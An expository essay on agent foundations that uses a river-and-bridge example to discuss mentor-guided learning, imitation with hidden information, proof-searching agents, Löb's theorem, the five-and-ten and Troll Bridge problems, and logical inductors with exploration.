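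With this extra assumption, the total regret falls to zero as T grows, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks. But progress is slow if describing a situation takes many numbers. Under the improved bounds that Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025, a million rounds require about 32,000 questions if one number describes a situation and over 500,000 if it takes ten, ignoring constants. The same paper extends the method to an agent that also wants rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while it asks less and less often.

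Both papers measure regret against the mentor. If the mentor always wades, an agent that always wades has zero regret, even if there is a safe bridge. The agent learns to wade without learning what would happen if it crossed the bridge, so it can't discover that its mentor is mistaken.

### Copying someone who knows more

A mentor with better information can mislead an agent without making any mistakes. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A mentor who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An agent that learns from recordings of the mentor sees that every opened box contains the prize. It then picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the mentor had made it, and becomes certain of a prize, although the true probability is 1/2.

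The same could happen at the river. Suppose the bridge is safe on half of all days, and a local guide can tell which days from marks that the agent doesn't notice. The guide crosses only on safe days, so every crossing the agent sees is successful. The agent might conclude that crossing is worth +10, but crossing on a day it chooses itself is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

Ortega and colleagues say that the agent should treat its own actions as interventions, which give no information about their hidden causes. If it does this in the prize example, its belief about where the prize is stays at 1/2 until it opens a box. It can still learn from the results of its actions.

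They also tried both methods on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The model expert chose the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent knew these figures but not which arm was best. In three runs of 20 rounds, an agent that treated its own choices as if the expert had made them settled on a wrong arm twice, and in one of those runs it never tried the best arm. An agent that treated its choices as interventions had mostly moved to the best arm by the end of all three runs.

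The first agent gets stuck because it takes its own choice of arm 3 as a sign that arm 3 is best. Each time it pulls arm 3, it multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then gives no reward, it multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds therefore double overall, and the agent becomes more confident in arm 3 even after an unrewarded pull. It also becomes more pessimistic about arm 1 because it is not pulling that arm.

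This is very close to a spurious counterfactual, since the agent avoids arm 1 because of its low opinion of it, then treats that avoidance as evidence for the opinion. Imitation can therefore bring back the kind of self-supporting error that forced trials were meant to remove. The agents described by Cohen and Hutter and by Kosoy avoid this mistake because they learn about the mentor's policy only when the mentor is choosing.

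Ortega and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the agent can observe whatever the expert knew, or if the expert is present during training. In the second case, the agent acts first, and the expert then reveals what it would have done in the agent's place. Collecting more recordings doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still has to make assumptions about the hidden information.

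The agents with mentors make such an assumption. The mentor's policy can depend only on the history, state or situation that the agent also sees. This excludes the guide, who every morning sees something new about the bridge that the agent doesn't see.

### A mentor like the agent, but braver

Evidence from another agent transfers best if that agent resembles the learner. A person who is afraid to cross a bridge learns little about whether it will hold a person by watching a squirrel run across every day. But an exact copy of the learner can't provide the evidence either, because it has the same fear and never crosses.

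As a rough illustration, suppose the other agent's resemblance to the learner is a number r between 0 and 1. The other agent crosses with probability 1 − r, and a safe crossing is evidence that applies to the learner with probability r. The chance of getting evidence that applies is then r(1 − r), which is at most 1/4 and is zero for both the copy (r = 1) and the complete stranger (r = 0).

The other agent should share the learner's traits that affect whether the bridge holds, such as weight, but differ in those that affect the decision to cross, such as nerve. These traits are hard to separate if people are afraid because they are heavy. The few heavy people who cross may be unusually nimble or know which planks are strong, so the learner faces the same problem of hidden differences as someone who imitates the guide.

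Letting a mentor take control separates the traits better than watching one act, because the mentor uses its own judgment but the learner's body. The result can still mislead if the outcome depends on how the learner makes decisions, as it does with the interviewer who reads source code.

### Losing a fear by watching

People can also lose a fear by watching someone else. Golkar and colleagues (2013), in *Other People as Means to a Safe End*, first taught participants to fear an image by pairing it with electric shocks. Some participants then saw the image without shocks, which is the usual extinction procedure. Others watched another person see the image without getting shocks. Watching reduced the fear more than direct extinction did, and it prevented the fear from returning. The other person's presence alone could not explain this, because the effect depended on that person being safe.

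Later work supports the general finding, but some of it is small-scale. *Watch and Learn*, a review of learning about threats from others, reports that Pan and colleagues reduced fear and avoidance most by combining direct and observed extinction. *A proof-of-concept study of vicarious extinction learning and autonomic synchrony* includes data from 13 young people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Their expectation of the unpleasant event fell as they learned by observation, but the 95 per cent interval for the drop was 0.17 to 2.61 points on a rating scale, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

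Being told that something is safe may work less reliably than watching someone encounter it safely. In *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*, watching someone respond positively to an unfamiliar animal protected children from later learning to fear it from others. A separate experiment found no evidence that written information gave this protection. But *Watch and Learn* describes a study of children aged seven to nine in which spoken reassurance reduced an existing fear as much as observation did.

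Another person's safe experience is real evidence, unlike an imagined tone. But participants still have to assume the experimenter will treat them the same way as the person they watched, and a suspicious participant could reasonably doubt that.

### A belief that nobody tests

Watching others doesn't help if everyone has the same fear. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) ask which false beliefs can survive in a population of patient people who learn rationally from experience. Their main example comes from the ancient Babylonian Code of Hammurabi. A person accused of a crime could be made to jump into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser got their house, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law relied on a belief that the river would drown the guilty and spare the innocent.

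Fudenberg and Levine compare this with a belief that lightning strikes criminals. The lightning belief can't last, because a patient young person has a reason to test it. Anyone who finds that it is false can profit from crime for many years. The belief about the river can last because it deters false accusers, who have much less reason to test it. They can accuse the wrong person only after a crime, and crimes are rare because would-be criminals expect witnesses to accuse them truthfully. An accuser who discovered that the river spares the guilty as often as the innocent might never have another chance to use the discovery.

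The same reasoning applies to a bridge that people seldom need. Suppose, as before, that everyone gives it a 0.1 chance of being sound, and that a first crossing is worth N − 9 to someone who expects to come to the river N times. If each person expects only five visits, a first crossing is worth −4, so everyone wades. Their children inherit the belief and a record with no crossings.

In a village of 1,000 such people, if the others could watch one person cross and apply the result to themselves, they would learn from that crossing whether 5,000 visits could be made safely. The crossing would be worth 5,000 − 9 = 4,991 to the village as a whole. The villagers could therefore gain by paying someone to cross, even though none of them would do it for their own benefit alone.

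A newcomer might also mistake the villagers' choices for independent evidence. Suppose the newcomer starts out thinking there is a 1 in 10 chance that the bridge is sound, and that a person would avoid a rotten bridge with probability 0.99 and a sound one with probability 0.5. After seeing ten villagers wade, the newcomer would lower that chance to about 1 in 8,300. But if all ten are acting on the same old rumour, they would have waded whether or not the bridge was sound. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the newcomer should still put the chance at 1 in 10.

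## Proving that the action is safe

Villagers who share a fear of the bridge could learn whether it is safe without crossing it if the answer followed from things they already knew. In chess, for example, a player who finds a forced checkmate that begins with a queen sacrifice knows that the sacrifice wins before anyone has tried it in that position, because the rules determine everything that can happen next.

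Any world with a short, known definition allows the same thing. Suppose a program defines the payoffs at the river, where A() stands for what the agent does and U() for what it gets:

```
U():
    if A() = cross: return 10
    if A() = wade:  return 0
```

To prove "if A() = cross, then U() = 10", the agent assumes that A() = cross and derives the value of U() from the program. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's habits or reasons, so it works just as well for an agent that has never crossed. But the agent has to assume that the program describes the real river accurately. If the program leaves out a rotten plank, the agent will fall in even though the proof is valid.

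Proof can also handle a world that depends on how the agent decides, unlike a model that treats the action as a free input. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses Newcomb's problem as its example. A small box contains 1,000. A large box contains 1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the large box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor runs the agent's own program, A(), so A() appears twice in the definition of the world, once where the predictor fills the large box and once where the agent chooses. The definition implies that taking only the large box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. An agent that regarded the contents as fixed would conclude that taking both always yields 1,000 more.

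### A valid proof that the ten is worth nothing

The trouble begins when an agent acts on proofs about itself. Demski and Garrabrant write out the five-and-ten problem as two short programs, each of which has access to the code of both:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
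    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent looks foolproof. The five really pays 5 and the ten really pays 10, so one would expect the search to find no proof with x greater than y, and the agent to take the ten by default. But let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0", and consider this argument:

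1. Suppose PA, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, proves P.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of P, as long as its search goes on for long enough.
3. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
4. Since A() is 5, U() is also 5, and what P claims about the five is true.
5. Since A() is not 10, what P claims about the ten is true too, because an if-sentence with a false condition is true.
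6. So P is true.

The argument shows that if P is provable, then P is true. It relies only on the two programs, so PA can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem is surprising because PA might seem able to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence P, since this means only that PA doesn't prove P if P is false. Löb showed that PA can prove this only when it can also prove P. His proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then P". It also proves that L is provable, because it can check the proof of L, and so it proves P. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". If PA also proves "if P is provable, then P", it can combine the two to prove "if L is provable,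 then P", which is equivalent to L. Since PA now proves L, it also proves that L is provable, and P follows.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is lopsided, since finding a proof can only lead it to take the five. Benson-Tilsen analyses a more even-handed agent, which tries the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, records the first one it can prove, and then takes the action with the higher recorded payoff. Suppose it tries 5 first for the five and 0 first for the ten. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would record 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, and would take the five. So if "the agent does not take the ten" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem again, it is therefore provable, and the agent takes the five. If the agent tried 10 first for both actions, it would take the ten.

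The argument works only because the agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs. Without that knowledge, it could not infer "this is the proof I will find" from "a proof exists that the ten yields 0".

An obvious fix is to ask what an arbitrary program would get by taking the ten, instead of what this agent would get. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives correct values if payoffs depend only on the action. He keeps the sentences about the agent because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves, such as the copy inside Newcomb's predictor.

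Another idea is to look for short proofs first. Demski and Garrabrant say that an even-handed agent would then take the ten, because the genuine proofs are very short in this case. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If a programmer replaced U() with a complicated program that always gave the same results, the genuine proof would have to deal with the added complexity, while the spurious proof would skip it. Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95 per cent certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95 per cent.

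### How the chicken rule blocks the argument

The chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action that it proves it will not take, breaks this argument at step 3. A proof of P, combined with the genuine proof that the ten yields 10, would prove that the agent does not take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, making P false instead of true, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle to learn that no dangerous proof exists. An ordinary program can only check proofs up to some length. This may be enough, because a spurious proof that the ten yields 0 can be extended in a few steps to a proof that the agent does not take the ten. If the agent has ruled out all proofs of that conclusion up to a million steps, any spurious proof must be at least nearly a million steps long. The agent will not find one if it searches only much shorter proofs for payoffs.

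Slepnev later found that an agent with an oracle does not need a separate chicken rule. Writing as cousin_it (2017), he describes such an agent in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The agent has finitely many possible actions and outcomes. It lists every sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome", uses the oracle to find which are provable, and takes the action in the provable sentence with the best outcome. "If I take the ten, I get 10" is always provable because it follows from the definition of U(). A proof that the ten yields 0 would do no harm, since the agent judges each action by the best outcome it can prove for that action.

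Demski commented that this agent has a kind of chicken rule built in. If it could prove that it would not take an action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome imaginable, and would want to take it. Benja Fallenstein qualified this, saying that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. Suppose 5 and 10 are the only possible payoffs, and the agent breaks ties by taking the ten. PA can then prove that the agent takes the ten, so it can also prove, vacuously, that taking the five yields 10. This is a spurious counterfactual, but the agent still takes the ten.

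*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that the same proof of optimal behaviour should cover both agents with an explicit chicken rule and agents that search from the best outcome downwards. An agent therefore doesn't need the explicit rule, but it still has to be disposed to take any action that it proves it won't take.

Offline learners assume the worst about actions missing from their data, while the proof-searching agent acts on the highest payoff it can prove. It can do this safely because, in a sound logic, it can prove a false payoff only for an action it does not take. An agent that learns from statistics lacks this protection, and if it assumed the best about every untried action, it would take even catastrophic ones, such as pressing a button that destroys the world.

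The agent also doesn't always need to know an exact payoff. In another comment on cousin_it's post, Demski suggests searching for proofs of lower bounds on expected payoffs. If wading is worth 0, a proof that crossing the bridge is worth at least 1 is enough for the agent to cross.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

Most payoffs are beyond the reach of proof. Nobody has a complete definition of a real river, and even a short definition may not be enough. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that can have a certain 5 or take an action that pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The agent takes the risky action only if PA proves that it pays 10, so it settles for 5. (What PA can prove about the risky action is stranger still, and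 is closely related to Troll Bridge.)

An agent without a proof might still have good reasons to think that a mathematical claim is likely. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) attempts to account for it. The paper points out that someone who starts out 10 per cent confident in a claim about a distant digit of π can become nearly certain that it is true or false just by calculating, whereas no amount of thought changes the probability that an unseen fair coin landed heads.

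Their algorithm, the logical inductor, sets the probability of a statement as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false. A slow process proves theorems one after another, which settles more and more of the bets. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast, and the algorithm sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

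This requirement makes the prices approach the correct values before the proofs are found. Suppose an engineer writes an endless series of programs, each testing the design of a longer bridge than the last, and all of them will eventually print "holds". A trader could buy a share in "this program prints 'holds'" for each program in turn. If the price stayed at 0.6, the trader would make 0.4 on each share and profit without limit. The inductor must therefore raise its prices, so it assigns a high probability to "holds" for later programs long before it could run them. In this way, an agent can become more confident about a bridge without observing anything new.

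### A bet that the market always refunds

To choose an action, the agent needs to know how well it will do if it takes that action, not just how probable a statement is. A trader can bet on this with a conditional contract, which the market refunds if the agent does something else. Sam Eisenstat, who has worked on logical inductors with Garrabrant and Demski, notes that traders can build such a contract from ordinary bets.

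Suppose a trader wants to bet, at a price of 0.05, that the ten pays well. It buys one share in "the agent takes the ten and gets paid well" and sells 0.05 of a share in "the agent takes the ten". If the agent takes the ten, the trader makes 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 when the agent is paid well and loses 0.05 when it is paid badly. If the agent takes the five, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. The deal costs nothing up front if the price of the first kind of share divided by the price of the second is 0.05, and this ratio is the conditional probability that the agent uses.

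Garrabrant's example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows how a rich trader can exploit the refund. The agent faces the five-and-ten problem again and again. In round n it gets a utility of 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten, and it follows this rule:

```
A(n):
    if E(utility given A(n) = 5) > E(utility given A(n) = 10): return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

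The inductor's prices determine both expectations. The rich trader keeps the expectation for the five at about 0.5 and the one for the ten at about 0, so the agent takes the five. The trader's bets on the five are accurate, and the market cancels its bets on the ten.

A poorer trader that prices the ten correctly can take the other side of the bets on it, but the market cancels that trader's bets too, so it never becomes rich enough to move the price. The inductor still satisfies its rules, because no trader is missing out on unlimited profits. Garrabrant concludes that some logical inductors lead the agent to settle on the five forever, which leaves open how common such inductors are.

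A commenter asked whether designers could solve the problem by funding traders that bet on every action before each decision, so that the market always gave each action a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat replied that this would not make the rich trader lose money, because that happens only if the agent actually takes the ten from time to time, whatever probability the market gives that action.

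Garrabrant's version of epsilon-exploration makes this happen. The agent takes any action whose price has fallen below ε and otherwise follows its usual rule. The rich trader then has to pay out on its bets about the ten, and the agent eventually takes the ten in all but a fraction ε of the rounds.

However, Garrabrant shows that the same agent does badly in a version of Newcomb's problem. It gets a utility of

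(A + 100p)/1000

where A is 5 or 10, depending on the bill it takes, and p is the inductor's own probability that it will take the five. An agent that reliably takes the five gets 105/1000, or 0.105. An agent that reliably takes the ten gets only about 0.01. But p is already fixed when the agent explores, so in every trial the ten appears to be worth 0.005 more than the five. The agent learns to take the ten and gives up about nine-tenths of what it could have had. Slepnev's proof-searching agent gets the million in its own version of Newcomb's problem without trying anything.

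### Payoffs that have to be guessed

Eisenstat also replied that logic can solve Garrabrant's original example without any exploration. The sentence "if the agent takes the ten, its utility is 1" follows directly from the definition of the payoffs. Suppose the inductor gives every proved statement a probability of 1 and keeps its prices consistent with propositional logic. If the price of "the agent takes the ten" is 0.001, then the price of "the agent takes the ten and its utility is 1" must also be 0.001. The ratio of the two prices is therefore 1, and traders cannot lower it, however much money they bet.

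But Eisenstat regards the five-and-ten problem as only an illustration. The inductor is meant for payoffs that the agent can't prove in the time it has and must estimate by generalising from other cases. He thinks handling these payoffs will require new ideas.

For example, suppose the bridge over the river holds if a very long calculation prints "holds", and the agent has no time to run it. Hundreds of similar calculations have printed "holds", so the inductor assigns a probability of 0.99 that this one will too. It assigns a probability of 0.001 that the agent crosses. It could still assign a probability of 0.00001 that the agent crosses and the calculation prints "holds". The conditional probability of "holds", given that the agent crosses, is then 0.00001/0.001 = 0.01. The agent therefore values crossing at 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−10) = −9.8, so it wades instead.

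When someone runs the calculation and it prints "holds", the market pays the traders who bet on that result. But because the agent did not cross, the market refunds every bet conditional on crossing, and the price of 0.01 does not change. The prices still imply that the calculation would come out differently if the agent relied on it, much as the suspicious agent fears about the bridge.

The agent could ignore the conditional price and use the 0.99 directly, which would make crossing worth +9.8. It would then be assuming that its choice is unconnected to the calculation. That is reasonable for a calculation about timber, but not for one that predicts what the agent will do, as in Newcomb's problem.

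Even without a hostile trader, conditional estimates get worse as their condition becomes less likely, as Appel notes in *Musings on Exploration*. If the price of "the agent crosses and the calculation prints 'holds'" is wrong by 0.0005, the conditional probability is wrong by 0.001 when the agent crosses half the time and by 0.5 when it crosses one time in a thousand.

### Practice that takes place in logic

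An agent that can't prove what a choice will lead to might still work through easier versions of it. Demski has argued that an agent that learns from logic can try a problem many times before facing it for real. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through positions, limited mainly by the time she has to think. Demski's argument requires that the agent can tell which imagined cases are relevantly like its own.

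A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* gives the extreme example of an agent with a brain of size 10^1000, which can simulate an agent with a brain of size 10^999 facing the five-and-ten problem. The smaller agent may explore at random, and the larger one can see what happens. An agent could then learn about a choice that it faces only once. Appel replied that the usual design still requires each agent to explore indefinitely, so the larger agent would learn faster but would not take fewer risks.

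Some calculations are too long for any agent to run. Arbital's *Learning and logic* describes a function f that is easy to define but far too slow to evaluate. Given x, the agent has to find a y for which f(x, y) = 1. If f were fast, the agent could try different values of y and learn from the results. Because f is slow, the agent has to learn from something else, and the author knew of no reasonable algorithm for doing so.

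Kosoy doubts that formal logic is the right tool. She argues that an agent needs a sequence of real experiences to learn from, since otherwise it would never discover the rules of chess. Demski accepts this, but replies that the experiences may be enough to teach the rules but not good play. Kosoy also says that researchers can explain how predicting the world helps an agent act well, but that she has seen no comparable explanation for proving theorems.

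Her alternative, which she calls half-baked, is an agent connected to a computer. The agent can run any program for a limited time, and it knows from the start that computations give consistent answers. Suppose it learns from a few observations that timber behaves according to a short program, but that program is too slow to run at the riverbank. A longer program gives the same answers quickly, but it is so complex that the agent would need a huge number of observations to learn it from timber alone. The agent can instead use its spare time to compare the two programs and discover that they agree. It can then predict, in time to act, how a bridge it has never used will behave.

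This gives the agent the right answer only if the short program is true of the bridge as well as of the timber the agent has observed. The computer can show that the two programs agree, but not that the short one is true of the bridge.

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposed a way to make an inductor itself learn about alternatives. The traders receive a possible action as an input and bet on what the world will be like if the agent takes it. The market therefore produces a separate set of predictions for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. This method doesn't divide by the probability of an action, so it never gives 0/0.

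But the algorithm judges traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took. Suppose two traders both predict 0.5 for the five, but one predicts 1 for the ten and the other predicts 0. As long as the agent takes the five, both traders have perfect records, and nothing in the agent's experience can show which is right about the ten. Benson-Tilsen writes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it only as a baseline.

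The function that maps each bill to its face value also takes the action as an input, and it gives the correct value for the ten. But someone supplied that function, whereas Benson-Tilsen's traders have to learn theirs from the agent's own choices.

### Appel's case against exploration steps

If logic can't always correct an agent's estimates, designers might go back to forcing it to explore. Appel opposes this partly because some actions are catastrophic. Appel also considers forced exploration an awkward break in the agent's reasoning, since the agent maximises expected utility except when it explores. By AIXI's own estimates, for example, its normal policy is worth more than the same policy with exploration added.

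Appel thinks an agent should explore when it believes the action is not an irreversible trap and expects to gain more from what it learns than it loses by trying. This calculation led the patient agent at the river to try the bridge if it expected at least ten visits. The usual setting for logical inductors can't represent this calculation because it scores each round separately, so an action in one round can't ruin later rounds. Appel recommends changing the setting instead of adding exploration to it.

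Appel admits that exploration solves the problem of an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, but proposes that the agent instead defer to a human early on, as Kosoy's delegating agents do. After that, Appel expects evidence from other sources to correct most false fears. An agent can learn how dangerous a nuclear arsenal is from small tests and models, and it can look for signs of a risky effect in a particle accelerator at lower energies first.

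A fear that is consistent with all such evidence must involve a special law of nature that applies only when the agent takes the feared action. Appel argues that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will give such a law very little weight. If the law takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis that includes it starts out about a millionth as likely as the one without it.

Whether a millionth is small enough depends on what the agent stands to lose. If the agent gains 10 by crossing the bridge, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster should stop it only if the disaster would mean a loss of about 10 million or more. Crossing a bridge rarely risks that much, but an agent that fears for the whole world could easily assign a larger loss to the disaster. It would then avoid the action even though it considered the fear almost certainly false.

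A commenter gave another reason for thinking that Appel underestimated traps. Some simple hypotheses predict everything correctly up to a critical moment and then go wrong. At that moment the agent faces an irreversible decision, and it can't tell from its past whether to trust the hypothesis. The commenter's solution is for the agent to let its adviser decide at exactly that point.

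## When taking the action would show that the agent's reasoning is broken

The chicken rule keeps a proof-searching agent from rejecting a good action, but only if the agent's logic is sound. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in PA has to act without knowing that its reasoning is consistent. In the Troll Bridge problem, that ignorance is enough to make the agent certain that a safe bridge would collapse if it crossed. Demski describes the problem in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Benson-Tilsen.

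A troll lives under the bridge at the river. It destroys the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. A safe crossing is worth +10, a collapse −10 and wading 0. In the first version of the problem, faulty logic means that PA is inconsistent. The agent's program, slightly simplified, appears below the payoffs:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
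    if A() = cross: return 10
    otherwise: return 0

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10": return cross
    otherwise: return wade
```

Like Slepnev's later agent, this one has a chicken rule built in, since a proof that it will wade would make it cross.

Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
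3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10, so PA proves this too.
4. PA can check that proof and follow the agent's program, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA therefore proves both that the agent gets −10 and that it gets 10, which makes PA inconsistent.
6. The troll destroys the bridge if PA is inconsistent, so the agent gets −10.
7. So if PA proves B, then B is true.

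PA can carry out this whole argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves B. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent wades.

A commenter pointed out that the published proof first supposes that the agent crosses and then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition, which is not valid in general. The proof above avoids this problem by first supposing that PA proves B.

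Demski objects that the agent is sure the bridge would collapse, when it ought to be unsure. He does not object to the wading itself, since an agent that acts only on proof cannot cross a bridge whose safety depends on something it cannot prove. The agent also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing the bridge. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, B is true only because the agent wades. B is therefore a spurious counterfactual, and the rule that was supposed to prevent these has failed to exclude it.

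### The short proof and the long one

Eisenstat came to this problem by challenging a conjecture by Garrabrant about what "would" means in mathematics. The conjecture was, roughly, that we can find out what would follow from a false statement by comparing proofs. If PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and has either no proof of the opposite or only a much longer one, then the agent would get −10 if it crossed.

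Eisenstat's counterexample, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is the agent that takes a guaranteed 5 because PA cannot prove that a risky action yields 10. The action yields 0 only if PA is inconsistent, but he shows that PA proves it yields 0. Suppose we add to PA the assumption that the agent takes the risky action and does not get 0. The extended theory proves that PA is consistent, since the agent would otherwise get 0. It also proves that the agent's search succeeded, and so that PA proves both that the agent takes the risky action and that it gets 10. A consistent PA that proves this cannot refute the added assumption, so the extended theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. PA therefore refutes the assumption, which means it proves that the risky action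 yields 0, and it does not prove that the action yields anything else.

Garrabrant's conjecture would imply that the agent really would get 0. Eisenstat thinks we should trust our intuition that this is wrong, because one step in the proof is an inference from the agent's action to the success of its search. He calls this "causally backwards", since the search causes the action. Deleting the arrows into the action in a causal diagram rules out such a step, but deduction in PA allows it, and he knew of no good equivalent in logic to deleting the arrows.

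The problem remains if the agent searches only proofs up to some length n. The length of the proof that the risky action pays 0 grows only like the logarithm of n, so making n a thousand times larger adds only a fixed amount to it. PA can now also prove that the action pays 10, by tracing the agent's program to the end and showing that it takes the 5. But that proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it, so the agent finds only the shorter proof, which supports the wrong answer.

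### A collapse that costs almost nothing

One might expect an agent that deals in probabilities to do better, since it can take a risk it can't rule out. Demski's second version of the problem tests this. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes, and it chooses like this:

```
if P(cross) = 0: cross
if P(wade) = 0: wade
otherwise: take the action with the higher conditional expectation,
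           and wade if they are equal
```

The first two lines are a chicken rule for probabilities. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first line.

Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation is then −10 for crossing and 0 for wading, so the last line cannot make the agent cross. If the agent crosses anyway, the first line must have made it cross, and the troll destroys the bridge. So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and the agent wades.

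The argument holds however small the loss is. If a collapse lost the agent only 0.000001, the agent would prove that crossing yields −0.000001, compare that with 0, and wade. An agent that weighed the risk would cross as long as it thought the chance of a safe crossing was more than about one in ten million. If it were 99 per cent confident that it was crossing for a good reason, it would value crossing at about 9.9. The agent in the example may be just as confident in its logic, but it doesn't use that confidence in its calculation, because it has already proved what crossing yields.

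Here the agent is making a mistake, whereas in the first version it was only reasoning strangely. If it gave crossing a higher value than wading, the last line would make it cross, and it would get 10.

Real agents do not know every consequence of their beliefs. A commenter suggested that an imperfect reasoner would go by a rough estimate, cross, and take its survival as evidence that its reasoning was sound. Demski replied that the proof still applies to such an agent, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Another commenter objected that Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent with a limited proof search. Demski cited Andrew Critch's version of the theorem, which covers limited searches, but admitted that more assumptions are needed because a limited search might not find the right proof.

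### Sending the agent across at random

It seems the agent could test the bridge by crossing it. If its designers made it cross now and then, it would surely discover that the bridge holds.

But Demski argues that forced exploration is a relative of the chicken rule, which makes an agent take an action if it proves that it won't. He gets from one to the other in small steps. The agent could instead take the action when it gives it probability zero, then when it gives it a probability below ε, and finally at random with probability ε, which is forced exploration. In every case, the agent takes the action for some reason other than its merits. So for an agent that explores, the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an exploration step, and also if PA is inconsistent.

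The new agent faces the bridge repeatedly and learns from what happens. With a small probability, it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise, it follows the probabilistic rule above, except that it breaks ties at random.

Suppose this agent can prove that crossing yields −10 in some round, and it crosses anyway. It can also prove that wading yields 0, so it must have crossed for some reason other than expecting a higher payoff. Either it was exploring, or its beliefs were inconsistent and the chicken rule made it cross. The troll destroys the bridge in both cases, so crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10 without assuming that such a proof exists, so it wades in every round when it isn't exploring.

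The trials then confirm the proof. Suppose the agent explores on 1 day in 100, and someone rebuilds the bridge after each collapse. The agent crosses about once in 200 days, loses 10 each time, and averages −0.05 a day. Its records accurately show that the bridge collapsed every time it crossed. An agent that explored just as often but crossed on all other days would average 9.85.

Demski makes the stronger claim that an exploring agent relying on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, getting +10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops. If he is right, an agent could lose its true belief about the bridge even after a long record of deliberate, successful crossings. It would then cross only when exploring, and each collapse would be consistent with what it had proved.

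Demski leaves out the proof of this claim, which he describes as a little more complicated than the others. His earlier post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski 2017), contains a proof sketch for a related agent. That agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, uses the early prices to choose a policy, and then follows that policy in responding to the better prices that come later. It takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem and does well in several versions of Newcomb's problem. On a troll bridge where wading is worth 5, a safe crossing 10 and a collapse 0, it apparently wades.

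In Demski's sketch, if the early prices already reflect a proof that crossing yields 0, the agent will choose a policy of not crossing. It then crosses only when it explores, and the troll destroys the bridge. Shortening the early stage only postpones this, because as long as the stage grows from one round to the next, however slowly, it will eventually be long enough for the inductor to find the proof. Demski says he has not checked the sketch in detail.

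Paul Christiano doubted the argument in a comment on the post. He suggested asking what happens in a market where one trader holds 90 per cent of the money, very much wants the agent to cross, and tries to make it do so. Demski answered that in some logical inductors the price of a statement jumps to 1 as soon as someone proves it, which would ruin the trader at once. In others the price moves quickly towards 1 but doesn't jump there. He expected the same result in those, but he could see how the difference might block the proof and agreed that someone should check.

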